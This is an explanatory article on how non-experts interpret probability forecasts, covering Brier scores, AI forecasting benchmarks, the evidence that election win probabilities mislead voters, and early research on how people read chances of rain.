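# How non-experts misread probability forecasts from AI advisors

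## What a probability forecast says and how it is checked

A probability forecast is a statement of how likely a future event is, such as "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow". AI systems now make such forecasts about weather, elections and world events, and public bodies can cite them to justify decisions. An AI advisor here means any AI system that gives people forecasts to help them make a choice, from a machine-learning weather model to a chatbot. Most of these people have no training in probability, and researchers disagree about how they interpret the numbers.

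A single outcome usually can't show whether a probability forecast was accurate. Suppose an AI advisor puts the chance of flooding in a town on Thursday at 20%. The mayor closes the schools, and no flood comes. Some residents say the forecast was wrong, while others say it was right because 20% is a low number and nothing happened. Neither conclusion is justified, since a 20% chance allows for both a flood and no flood.

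Suppose an AI advisor tells a mayor that there is a 20% chance of a flood on Thursday, and Thursday stays dry. The dry day is very weak evidence against the forecast, which gave an 80% chance of no flood. If a resident suspects that the real chance of a flood was only 1%, then a dry Thursday had a probability of 0.99 on the resident's view and 0.80 on the advisor's. The dry day therefore favours the resident's view by a factor of 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. A flood would have favoured the advisor's view by a factor of 20. Whether the mayor should have closed the schools is a separate question, which depends on the decision threshold, the probability of a flood above which closing them is better than keeping them open.

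### Single events and reference classes

"A 20% chance of flooding on Thursday" is a single-event probability, a number attached to one event that will either happen or not. To test the number against experience, people need a reference class, which is the set of cases the probability refers to.

Thursday belongs to many sets of days. Suppose the river floods on 1 in 100 autumn days, on 5 in 100 autumn days after a wet week, and on 20 in 100 days when the upstream gauge reads what it does now. All three frequencies can be correct at once, and each is in some sense the chance of a flood on Thursday. The advisor's 20% makes sense only when given with the gauge readings. Residents who are told only "20%" have to choose a set of days themselves, and they may not pick the same one.

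The problem is worse for elections and treaties, because nobody has a hundred similar cases to count. But one class of cases is always available, namely all the occasions when the same forecaster gave the same number.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen, and when the forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about 20% do. Testing calibration requires a long record of forecasts, much longer than the ten in the example below, because a single flood forecast cannot show whether the probabilities match the frequencies.

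The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. For a yes-or-no question, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gives the score as (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect record scores 0, and a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

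Take ten forecasts at 70%, and let seven of the ten events happen. On each of those seven the gap is 0.3, and its square is 0.09. On each of the other three the gap is 0.7, and its square is 0.49. The score is

(7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = (0.63 + 1.47) / 10 = 0.21

A second forecaster answers 50% to the same ten questions. The gap between forecast and outcome is 0.5 whatever happens, so every squared gap is 0.25, and so is the average. This is why 0.25 is the usual benchmark for an uninformed forecast. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* attributes this score to "a perpetual fence-sitter".

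The step from 0.25 to 0.21 looks small for a forecaster whose calibration was perfect. Most of what remains comes from the events themselves. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster states f, the expected score works out as

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term. The second is the penalty for stating something other than the true chance, and it is zero only when f equals p. If p is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% expects a score of 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% expects 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, no better than someone who says 50%. Statisticians call this kind of score strictly proper because forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating a number higher or lower than the true chance.

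A forecast can be well calibrated and still be of little use. Suppose it rains in a town on 60 days out of 200. One forecaster looks up that average and announces 30% every morning. Another gives 90% on 50 of the days, and it rains on 45 of them; on the remaining 150 days the forecast is 10%, and it rains on 15. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score (0.09, against 0.21 for the first), and only the second helps a school choose a day for its summer fair. The first forecaster lacks discrimination, which *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* describes as consistently giving higher probabilities to the outcomes that occur than to those that do not. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. An agency's claim that its AI advisor is well calibrated may therefore be true even if the system only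 repeats the long-run average.

### Three kinds of AI advisor

How easily anyone can run these checks depends on what sort of system produced the number.

Weather and flood forecasts come from physical or statistical models that now rely partly or entirely on machine learning. They are the easiest forecasts to check because the same model issues the same kind of forecast for the same places every day, and the outcome is known within days. The Brier score is the most common measure for a "chance of rainfall" forecast, according to *Brier score*, a page in the documentation of the scores software package.

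Risk scores give the probability that a particular person will fall ill, default on a loan or commit another crime. The reference class is people with similar records, and the person may object that they are not typical of it. The outcome may not be known for years. A high score can also lead a doctor to treat a patient and so prevent the predicted illness, which makes the score look wrong. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) reports that misunderstandings of the Brier score, which is used to check such forecasts, are fairly common even in work on clinical prediction, and that misleading statements in the literature sometimes reinforce them.

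The newest kind is the language model that forecasts world events. Developers run a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a scaffold, a program that guides it through a long research process. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how one such system, made by FutureSearch, estimated the chance that the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents (helper processes with their own tasks) and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it returned 7%, with its reasons and 212 sources. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5 to 10%.

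That agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't verify the answer. All of them could have relied on the same published material, and nobody can score the answer before 2040. For a question like this, a reader has to rely on the forecaster's record on other questions.

### How accurate AI forecasters are

The best-known record of that kind is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks the institute releases new questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Half are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from regularly updated data such as stock prices or counts of protests. The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who coined the term,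 is the institute's president.

Karger and colleagues found that in the first round, in 2024, the superforecasters clearly beat every model, and the best models did only about as well as the median of a survey of the general public. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the superforecasters were still ahead by a modest margin. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current material and filters it, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then examines the reasoning and produces a final number.

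"Statistically indistinguishable" here means only that a test did not find a difference in accuracy, which does not establish that there is none. The institute tested the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters are equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41. If the two really were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16.

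The leaderboard reports accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100, the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, the square root of which is 0.5, giving an index of 50. The ten forecasts at 70% have an index of about 54. In early 2026, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and an index of 70.6, while the best AI systems had a Brier score of 0.103 and an index of 67.9.

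The superforecasters' score of 70.6 can be read as the score of a person who gives 70.6% to each event that happens and 29.4% to each that does not. The score is easily misread as "right 71% of the time". Someone who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that does not is on the correct side every time, but scores 51. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, calls the superforecasters' performance "a lot better than guesswork and a lot worse than omniscience".

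The square root also gives forecasters an incentive, on a single question, to report 0% or 100% instead of their real estimate. Over hundreds of questions, this incentive almost disappears. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, like the Brier score, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected.

By October, according to Harford, the leaderboard stood at 68.9 for the superforecasters and 68.8 for the best specialised AI. The superforecasters' index had dropped from 70.6, although it still rested on forecasts they had made in 2024. The index can change without new forecasts because it is adjusted for how hard the questions were, and part of that adjustment shifts as new questions arrive. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of the data, Dominus (2026) traced the effect on market questions, where the superforecasters' index fell by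 4.7 points in four months although none of their forecasts had changed. The index is therefore useful for comparing two forecasters on the same day, but not for comparing either with an older figure.

The adjustment matters because today's AI systems answer different questions from those the superforecasters answered in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects mainly that this human record is old. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but the facts are not in dispute. Thirty-nine superforecasters submitted forecasts once, in July 2024, and every later AI system has been compared with those forecasts. Good Judgment adds that they worked largely alone and hardly revised their answers, whereas its superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts, and research has found that teams beat individuals. The institute concedes that its comparison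 grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The parity result probably holds despite the objection, because a contest with fresh human forecasts gave a similar result. The forecasting website Metaculus sets a team of ten professional forecasters, its Pros, against a team of the ten best bots. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, both teams answered the same 99 questions in early 2026. The Pros had three days for each question and could talk to one another, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. The Pros finished 1.25 points per question ahead, a lead too small to rule out luck. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the lead shrank to 0.26 points in the summer round.

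On a yes-or-no question where the event happens, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros' probability. If the Pros gave 70% to something that then happened, the summer gap would correspond to a bot forecast of 69.8%, and the Pros' 20-point lead in the second quarter of 2025 would correspond to one of about 57%.

Individual Pros still look strong, having taken the top four places in the summer ranking. Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a season-long contest open to people and bots. Humans finished first and second in the spring 2026 Cup, and Preseen's bot came third. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) noted that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot was in the lead and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, likens such results to exhibition matches. The autumn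 Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

By December 2026, the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best human ones on ordinary questions about world events. But the probability a resident gets from an AI may not be as accurate as those forecasts.

One reason is that most people use a general chatbot, which forecasts less well than the system at the top of the table. Harford puts language models without special tuning at just over 61 on the index, slightly below the 62.8 of an ordinary human forecast. The gap between general and specialised models may close soon. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are only about six months behind.

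Some of the accuracy also comes from prediction markets. On market questions, ForecastBench gives its forecasters, both human and AI, a recent market price. Dominus compared 527 entries with a forecaster who simply copied that price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after the analysis allowed for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 on these questions without the price, barely above the score for always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. This doesn't make the forecasts inaccurate, but when an AI advisor agrees with a prediction market, a resident may not be getting an independent second opinion.

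The parity results also concern plain questions of the form "will this happen?" A mayor is more likely to need a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025, and that experts at the institute still thought the systems were weaker than top superforecasters a year later.

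### Trust and reliance

A good record therefore supports trust in some of an advisor's forecasts but not others. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the advisor's accuracy on the kind of question being asked. A resident with calibrated trust might trust a flood model's forecast for tomorrow, doubt a chatbot's forecast of next year's election, and revise either judgment if that advisor's record changes.

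Reliance is acting on an advisor's output, which people can do without trusting the advisor. A mayor who doubts the flood model may still close the schools because the emergency plan requires it. People can also trust an advisor without acting on its output. A parent who believes the model may still send a child to school because nobody is at home.

An Astral Codex Ten post calls it foolish to doubt AI forecasters on the kind of question used in forecasting tournaments. Its author then asked two of them how likely the United States and China were to agree to a treaty to slow down AI, a cause his own movement was funding heavily. They gave it 1% and 2.2%. He stayed hopeful, reasoning that such an unusual question fell outside what the systems are probably good at, though he admits that this is "a bad look". His response could equally be calibrated trust or a convenient excuse, and nobody can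 tell which without a record of how the systems have done on questions of that type.

Residents of the town that may flood face the same difficulty with less information, and there are four main views of what happens when such people receive a probability. Some researchers think probabilities mislead the public because people misunderstand what the forecaster meant. Others answer that people without training can use probabilities when forecasters state them well. A more recent view is that people misread forecasts from AI advisors in additional ways, beyond the ways they misread any forecast. And some critics argue that a probability alone cannot justify a public decision, even if every resident reads it correctly.

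## The election evidence that probabilities mislead the public

The case that probabilities mislead the public rests mostly on American elections, where forecasters publish both the percentage of the vote they expect a candidate to get and the candidate's percentage chance of winning, called the win probability. Researchers who hold this view argue that some voters confuse the two numbers, that many more take a high win probability as a sign of a lopsided race, and that some of these people then don't vote. The forecasts came from statistical models of opinion polls, not from chatbots, but a voter who reads "85%" on a news site has much the same problem interpreting it as a resident who reads "20%" in a flood warning.

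### What forecasters published in 2016

Before the presidential election of 8 November 2016, the well-known forecasters all favoured Hillary Clinton over Donald Trump. Pew Research Center's *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters* puts their estimates of her chance of winning at 70% to 99%. The lowest, about 71%, came from Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight. The New York Times (2016) gave her 85%, and compared her chance of losing to a professional kicker's chance of missing a 37-yard field goal. BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) lists 89% from PredictWise, which draws on betting markets, 90% from a model in Slate and 92% from Daily Kos. HuffPost's *It's Finally Election Day, And Things Look Good For Democrats* (2016) gave her a 98.2% chance and Trump "essentially no path" to victory.

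The highest figure, 98 to 99%, came from the Princeton Election Consortium, a site run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang. *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* (Wang, 2016), posted two days before the vote, explains the figure. State polls put Clinton 2.6 points ahead on Wang's measure, and he had assumed that the polls would typically miss by less than one point. A typical miss of 1.1 points would have lowered her chance to 95%, and Wang thought his method could not plausibly give less than about 91%. He also tried a miss of 5 points, which brought the result close to FiveThirtyEight's, but he could find no precedent for so large an error against the front-runner. *Final Projections 2016* (Wang, 2016), posted on election day, gave Clinton a 93% chance, using the 1.1-point error and a lead that had slipped to 2.2 points.

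Wang also wrote that the presidential race was "basically settled" at either 91% or 99%, and that people who wanted to make a difference should work on Senate or House campaigns. So at least one forecaster considered 91% close enough to certain to base his advice to readers on it.

Trump's victory does not by itself show that any of these probabilities was wrong, because unlikely events sometimes happen, but it does favour some over others. FiveThirtyEight had given Trump about a 29% chance and HuffPost under 2%, so the result favours FiveThirtyEight's forecast over HuffPost's by a factor of roughly 17. BuzzFeed News also computed Brier scores across the states and found that FiveThirtyEight did best and HuffPost and Daily Kos did worst. Wang had picked more state winners than anyone, 46 plus the District of Columbia, but the polls had underestimated Trump in many states at once. Wang later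 admitted underestimating this shared error by a factor of five.

*Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes the political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, who argue that presidential elections are too rare for anyone to establish which forecasters are good. Forecasts for the fifty states add little evidence if they all miss together, because they are then closer to one test than to fifty. So when one site gave Clinton a 71% chance of winning in 2016 and another gave her 99%, voters had no long track record to help them choose between the two.

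Silver blamed journalists for the misreading. In an interview with Pazzanese (2017), *Statistician Nate Silver says conventional wisdom, not data, killed 2016 election forecasts*, he said the media had been confident of a Clinton win but the public had not been especially confident. Survey data partly support him. According to iMediaEthics, a site that reviews media conduct, 35% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans expected the leading candidate to win "by quite a bit", so most Democrats did not expect an easy win. But the Democratic figure was unusually high for a recent election, which prompted the main experiments on the subject.

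### How a small lead becomes a high probability

Some of the trouble lies in the arithmetic, before anyone misreads anything. Suppose polls typically miss the final margin between two candidates by 3 points, in the sense that the misses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. The leader's chance of winning is then

chance = Φ(lead / typical error)

where Φ(x) is the portion of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its centre. A lead of 4 points is 1.33 standard deviations, and about 91% of the curve lies below that point.

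| Lead in the polls | Split of the vote | Chance of winning, typical error 3 points | Chance of winning, typical error 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 51 to 49 | 75% | 66% |
| 4 points | 52 to 48 | 91% | 79% |
| 6 points | 53 to 47 | 98% | 88% |

If one voter in a hundred switches to the leader, a 51–49 race becomes a 52–48 race, and the leader's chance of winning rises from 75% to 91%. The probability looks more lopsided than the vote because it measures how likely the leader is to win, and a narrow lead makes a win very likely when polls measure it well.

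An error of 3 points is realistic for national polls. FiveThirtyEight's *Trump Is Just A Normal Polling Error Behind Clinton* (2016) compared polls from the last week with the results of the twelve presidential elections from 1968 to 2012, and found an average miss of 2.0 points on the margin. The standard deviation, which gives more weight to large misses such as the 7.2 points in 1980, is about 2.7. With a 3-point error, the 2.6-point lead Wang gave Clinton would have meant about an 81% chance of winning.

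The right-hand column of the table shows how much the probability depends on the error a forecaster assumes, and forecasters often assume too little. A poll's published margin of error usually covers only the chance variation in who is sampled. The real error, which includes other problems such as people refusing to answer, is about twice as large. A forecaster who assumed 1.5 points of error instead of 3 would give a candidate with a 4-point lead a 99.6% chance of winning, and readers couldn't tell from that number that the assumed error was too small.

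A reader who sees "91%" for the candidate with the 4-point lead and takes it for a vote share will imagine a landslide of 91 to 9, when the forecast is 52 to 48. This mistake is easier to make when the probability is less extreme and so more plausible as a vote share. Time (2016) reported that FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave Clinton a 71.8% chance of winning and 48.5% of the popular vote. A headline has room for only one of these percentages, so readers can mistake her chance of winning for her vote share.

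A different reader may understand that 91% is a chance but still round it up to certainty. Someone who did this in ten unrelated elections, each with a 91% favourite, would have a 61% chance of being wrong at least once. The journalist David Leonhardt, quoted by Pew Research Center, explains that people accept that a hundred rolls of a die will include some 1s, but when they see a probability for one event they tend to ask, "Is this going to happen or not?"

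### The survey experiment

The most thorough test of these misreadings is *Projecting Confidence*, by Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, which circulated in 2018 and appeared in the *Journal of Politics* in 2020. The researchers showed 4,151 members of a Pew survey panel a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Candidate A had good qualifications and most of the same views as the participant, and Candidate B had neither. Some participants saw A's expected share of the vote, some saw A's chance of winning, and some saw both. The vote shares ranged from 45% to 55%, and the matching win probabilities from 13% to 87%. Half of those who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 points.

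Everyone then rated how certain they were about whether A would win or lose, guessed A's share of the vote, and judged how likely A was to win. People who saw only the win probability were more certain than people who saw only the vote share, by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was larger when A was ahead. The other two questions produced a more complicated result, which is clearest at the top of the range:

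| What people saw | Average guess at A's vote share | Average judgment of A's chance |
|---|---|---|
| "55% of the vote" | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| "87% chance of victory" | 64.6% | 69.9% |
| Correct answer in the experiment | 55% | 87% |

People who saw that candidate A had an 87% chance of winning expected A to win by about 29 points, when the matching forecast was a 10-point lead. This is the strongest evidence for the view that probabilities mislead. The error would probably matter more in a presidential race, where a candidate needs a lead of only 3.4 points to have an 87% chance, given a typical polling error of 3 points.

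Some people mistook the win probability for the vote share. Of those who saw only a win probability, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it. Of those who saw only a vote share, 0.6% gave a share that matched the win probability they had not seen. Westwood and colleagues round the 8.6% to "roughly 1 in 10", though 1 in 12 is closer. Far more participants, 38% of the total, gave the same number for A's vote share and A's chance of winning. This is a looser sign of confusion, because 17% of all participants answered 50% to both questions, which may mean only that they thought the race was close or didn't want to think about it.

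Copying the probability down as the vote share can't explain most of the overestimate. If 8.6% of the people who saw "87%" wrote down 87% as the vote share, the rest must still have guessed about 62.5% on average. Copying would then account for about 2 of the 8 points between this group's average guess and that of people who saw the vote share. Most of the effect came from people who knew that 87% was not the vote share but still thought it implied a big win.

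Showing people both the win probability and the vote share reduced confusion between the two, and only 2.1% gave the probability as the vote share. But their judgments of A's chance of winning were further from the stated probability than those of people who saw the probability alone, perhaps because the modest vote share made them doubt it.

### Did the probability make people more accurate?

FiveThirtyEight spent much of a February 2018 podcast criticising the study. Its best objection, which the table supports, was that win probabilities gave people a more accurate idea of a candidate's chance of winning than vote shares did. People who saw "87%" underestimated A's chance, putting it at about 70%, but people who saw "55% of the vote" put it even lower, at about 60%.

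In *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"*, Messing conceded that probabilities convey slightly better whether a candidate will win. He replied that the paper was about confusion, not accuracy, and that people can be confused and still give a more accurate answer. Pew Research Center, where Messing then worked, had also said that the study does not show people overestimating a candidate's chance of winning.

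The two sides are therefore describing different errors. A win probability makes people overestimate the size of the victory, while a vote share makes them underestimate its likelihood. Which error is worse depends on what the reader needs to know. Someone placing a bet needs to know the chance of winning, while a voter deciding whether the race is close enough to bother voting may rely on the margin they imagine.

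Readers may also have good reasons for answering 70% after reading 87%. Westwood and colleagues note that forecasters tend to underestimate polling error, that races change before election day, and that participants had heard about the failed forecasts of 2016. A reader who discounts the number for these reasons has understood it. The experiment can't distinguish this reader from one who confused the chance of winning with the share of the vote and gave an answer between the two.

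The podcast hosts also questioned how 55% of the vote, plus or minus 2 points, could be equivalent to an 87% chance. They were right to question it, because the code that Messing published in reply uses two different measures of uncertainty. The researchers had simulated 20 polls whose results varied with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The 87% is calculated from that standard deviation, while the "plus or minus 2" describes the much smaller uncertainty in the average of the 20 polls. If the 2-point margin were the whole uncertainty, candidate A would be about five standard errors above 50% and practically certain to win.

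So the claim that the two formats carried the same information is wrong, but readers still misread the forecasts. A vote share of 55% with a 2-point margin was the more decisive forecast, yet the people who saw it were less certain. They seem to have ignored the margin, since their answers were no different from those of people who weren't shown it.

### The voting game

The more serious charge against win probabilities is that they keep people from voting. The theory behind it is a formula that the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook set out in 1968. A person votes if

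P × B + D > C

where P is the chance, as the voter sees it, of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if the preferred side wins, D is the satisfaction of doing one's civic duty, and C is the cost of voting, such as time off work. A forecast that makes the race look settled lowers P.

Asking people whether they would vote reveals little, because saying yes takes no effort. About 93% of participants in the survey experiment said they would, whichever forecast they had seen. Westwood and colleagues therefore built a game in which voting cost money, and 1,171 people from an online panel played five rounds each. Every player started with $15 and was randomly assigned to one of two teams. A vote cost $1 and supposedly raised the team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost.

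Before deciding, players saw their team's expected vote share, between 40% and 60%, and its chance of winning. The researchers drew both numbers at random and required only that they fall on the same side of 50%. This let them estimate the effect of each number separately.

Players voted less often as the win probability moved away from 50%. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the probability was 20 points from 50%, and by 6.9 percentage points when it was 40 points away. The vote share had no detectable effect.

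That contrast is less sharp than it sounds. The estimated effect of one extra point of vote share was −0.13 percentage points, against −0.17 for one extra point of win probability. The vote share estimate was much less precise, partly because the shares stayed within 10 points of even. Players may have reacted similarly to each point of either measure. If so, win probabilities discourage voting mainly because the same 4-point lead becomes a larger number when expressed as a win probability. However, the researchers found that win probability had the larger effect once they put both measures on a common scale.

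The game also suggests that people can be discouraged from voting without mistaking a chance of winning for a vote share. After each round, players reported the two numbers they had just seen. Excluding those who got them wrong did not materially change the result, and players who showed a good grasp of probability on a numeracy test reacted like everyone else.

A player who wanted money should nearly always have abstained. A deciding vote turned a $2 loss into a $2 gain, so it was worth $4. Voting cost $1, so it made sense only if the chance of casting the deciding vote was above 25%, which is almost never true in a large group. A high win probability nudged players towards abstaining, the profitable choice, but they did not calculate that it was profitable. When the researchers told 238 new players that the group had about 32 members, or 64, or as many as 512, the group size made no difference.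 Players seem to have used the win probability to judge roughly whether their vote might matter.

### Turnout in a real election

Real voters have reasons to vote that the players lacked, such as civic duty, which few people would feel much of towards a randomly assigned team. iMediaEthics also objects to the payoffs, because paying $1 to vote and then winning or losing $2 is not much like voting in a real election. The site therefore would not apply the 3.4-point drop to real turnout, and calls the findings suggestive at best.

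Its other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an 85% forecast for Clinton is also a 15% forecast for Trump, so it should discourage both sets of supporters. The researchers found no sign in the game that players on the favoured team reacted differently from players on the other team, which supports this objection. For forecasts to have hurt Clinton on balance, her supporters must have seen more of them or reacted more strongly. Westwood and colleagues offer evidence for both. The sites that published win probabilities had left-leaning audiences on social media, cable channels with liberal viewers mentioned the probabilities more often, and in the survey experiment the extra certainty was greatest among people whose candidate was ahead. But nobody recorded which voters in 2016 had seen which forecast.

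The closest thing to an estimate of how forecasts affect turnout comes from surveys going back to 1952. People who expected one candidate to win by quite a bit were about 2.5% less likely to vote than people who expected a close race. In 2016, 15 percentage points more Democrats than Republicans expected such a win. iMediaEthics multiplied the two figures to estimate that Democratic turnout fell by about 0.4%. Trump won Michigan by 0.2%, Pennsylvania by 0.7% and Wisconsin by 0.8%, and Clinton needed all three to win the election. The estimate probably overstates the effect of forecasts, because it attributes the whole gap in expectations to them and assumes that those expectations caused people to stay at home.

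Studies of real voting show that people respond to how close a race seems. In French overseas territories that voted after exit polls from the mainland were released, turnout was 12 percentage points lower. Early calls by American television networks, made while polling stations in the West were still open, had small effects. In one field experiment, researchers telephoned people with poll results that showed a closer race, and turnout rose among those they reached. Postcards with similar messages had no effect, though nobody knows how many people read them. Westwood and colleagues review these studies, all of which concern news about closeness. None compares a win probability with a vote share for the same race, and the researchers say their own game needs a follow-up in the field.

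Officials and traders can also act on a forecast. James Comey, then director of the FBI, later said he had been certain that Clinton would win when he told Congress, shortly before the election, that he was reopening the investigation into her emails. Confidence in a Clinton victory was reportedly also one reason for the Obama administration's muted response to Russian interference. Neither case shows that a published probability produced the confidence. Better evidence comes from election night in 2018, when an error in how FiveThirtyEight's live forecast handled partial counts briefly put Republicans' chance of keeping the House at 60%. Soon afterwards, their odds on the betting site PredictIt also rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds briefly jumped. Traders could see the same partial counts, so the forecast may not have been the only cause.

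### Forecasts during the 2022 midterms

*Swaying the Public?*, by Yang, Cai and colleagues, is the closest anyone has come to a field test. The Northwestern University team built its own model of 33 races for governor in the 2022 midterm elections and published live forecasts on a website. The team questioned 1,327 people in 15 states before they saw the site. Of these, 1,020 came back in the days before the election to view the forecast for their own state, and 884 returned afterwards to see it next to the result.

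Each visitor saw one of four displays, chosen at random. One showed 100 possible outcomes as a single set of dots, with a caption such as "out of 100 possible election outcomes, Kemp wins 73". Another gave each candidate a separate set of dots. A third used a pair of shaded bars to show the range of votes each candidate might get, and the last animated balls dropping through a board of pegs.

Forecasts favouring a Democrat raised visitors' reported positive emotions by 0.35 on a seven-point scale and lowered their negative ones by 0.30. Visitors' trust in election forecasts also rose, by 0.50 where a Democrat was ahead and by 0.82 where a Republican was. In Nevada, the only state where the favourite lost, the team estimated that trust in the forecast's competence was 0.28 lower than it would have been after a correct forecast, a fairly small difference.

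The study shows less about voting than its title suggests. The researchers first asked about intentions to vote when people were already looking at a forecast, so they can compare the displays but can't tell whether seeing a forecast raised or lowered those intentions. Where a Republican was ahead, people who saw the shaded bars rated their intention to vote 0.78 points higher than people who saw the single set of dots. In written answers, 76 of the 258 people who saw the bars mentioned that a close race makes a vote count, compared with 30 of the 264 who saw the single set of dots.

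Win probabilities don't adequately explain this result, although their critics would predict it because the bars showed overlapping vote shares and the dots came with a count of wins. The display with two sets of dots also gave a count of wins, yet intentions to vote were 0.73 points higher with it than with the single set. Seeing both candidates side by side may have made the race look close, whatever odds the caption gave.

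The written answers also suggest that forecasts encourage some people to vote and discourage others. In the wave before the election, 100 responses mentioned that a favourite's supporters might relax, and 74 mentioned that the prospect of winning would encourage them. For a candidate who was behind, 61 mentioned giving up and 92 mentioned rallying to the underdog. In 302 of the 1,059 responses, people wrote that they would vote anyway or decide on other grounds. The respondents were unusually keen voters, since 77% reported voting in an election where turnout was about 46%. Yang and colleagues declined to recommend any of the four displays.

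The evidence that people misread win probabilities is much stronger than the evidence that this affects turnout. A large experiment found that people shown a win probability expect a much bigger victory than the forecast implies. This misreading may have kept a noticeable number of Americans from voting in 2016, but nobody has shown that it did.

### Vote shares with ranges

Critics of win probabilities mostly want forecasters to go back to vote shares. Messing quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman and the political scientist Julia Azari, who concluded after 2016 that the traditional estimate with a margin of error expresses polling uncertainty best. Westwood and colleagues doubt that teaching the public would help, because they think probabilities are "inherently unintuitive", but Messing wrote that they were not calling for an end to election projections.

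A vote share with a range makes a close race look close, and it uses a unit that people know from past elections. But it leaves readers to work out the chance of winning, which people in the survey experiment did badly. Suppose a poll gives a candidate 52% of a two-way vote, with a margin of error of 4 points. The margin of error is about two standard errors, so the candidate is one standard error above 50% and has an 84% chance of being ahead. Many newspapers would call that a statistical tie. Readers who can't do the calculation can't get the 84% from the range, and most readers in the experiment appear to have skipped the range anyway.

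If vote-share forecasts do keep more people voting, they may do so by leaving voters with a false belief about how close the race is. People who saw "55% of the vote" thought the race was nearly even, when the favourite had an 87% chance of winning. Higher turnout, even if welcome, would be poor evidence that vote shares inform people better.

National vote shares also don't reflect how a president is elected. The winner needs a majority in the Electoral College, where votes are awarded state by state, so a candidate can lead the national vote and lose. Readers could not have worked out how likely Clinton was to lose this way from her 48.5% vote share in FiveThirtyEight's forecast, even with a range that accurately showed its uncertainty.

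The advice to report an expected quantity, such as vote share, instead of a probability is harder to follow outside elections. A flood forecaster can replace "20%" with an expected river height and a range, which residents may find easier to picture, but the mayor still needs to know how likely the water is to come over the wall. For a question such as whether two countries will sign a treaty, there is no comparable quantity, so the forecaster can only give a probability.

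## The weather evidence that people can use probabilities

American weather forecasters have given the public percentage chances of rain since 1965, so researchers have had decades to study how people interpret them. Many of these researchers think people can use a probability once they know what event it refers to. A resident who misreads "a 20% chance of flooding on Thursday" may understand 20% but not know whether it refers to one street or the whole town. Readers face the same problem when the percentage comes from an AI model.

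### A chance of what?

The argument starts with a 1980 survey that Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) discuss in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*. Murphy and colleagues asked 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them college students, what a 30% precipitation forecast means. The most common answer, chosen by 56%, was a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area. The official meaning, chosen by 39%, is a 30% chance of rain at any one point in the area, such as the respondent's house. Only 3% thought it would rain for 30% of the time, and 3% thought it would rain over 30% of the area. Murphy and colleagues concluded that people understood the probability but misunderstood the event it referred to.

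The two events can have very different chances. As Juanchich and Sirota (2018) explain in *Not as gloomy as we thought*, the US National Weather Service weights the chance of rain by area. In its simplest form the calculation is

chance at any one point = chance of rain somewhere × share of the area that would get wet

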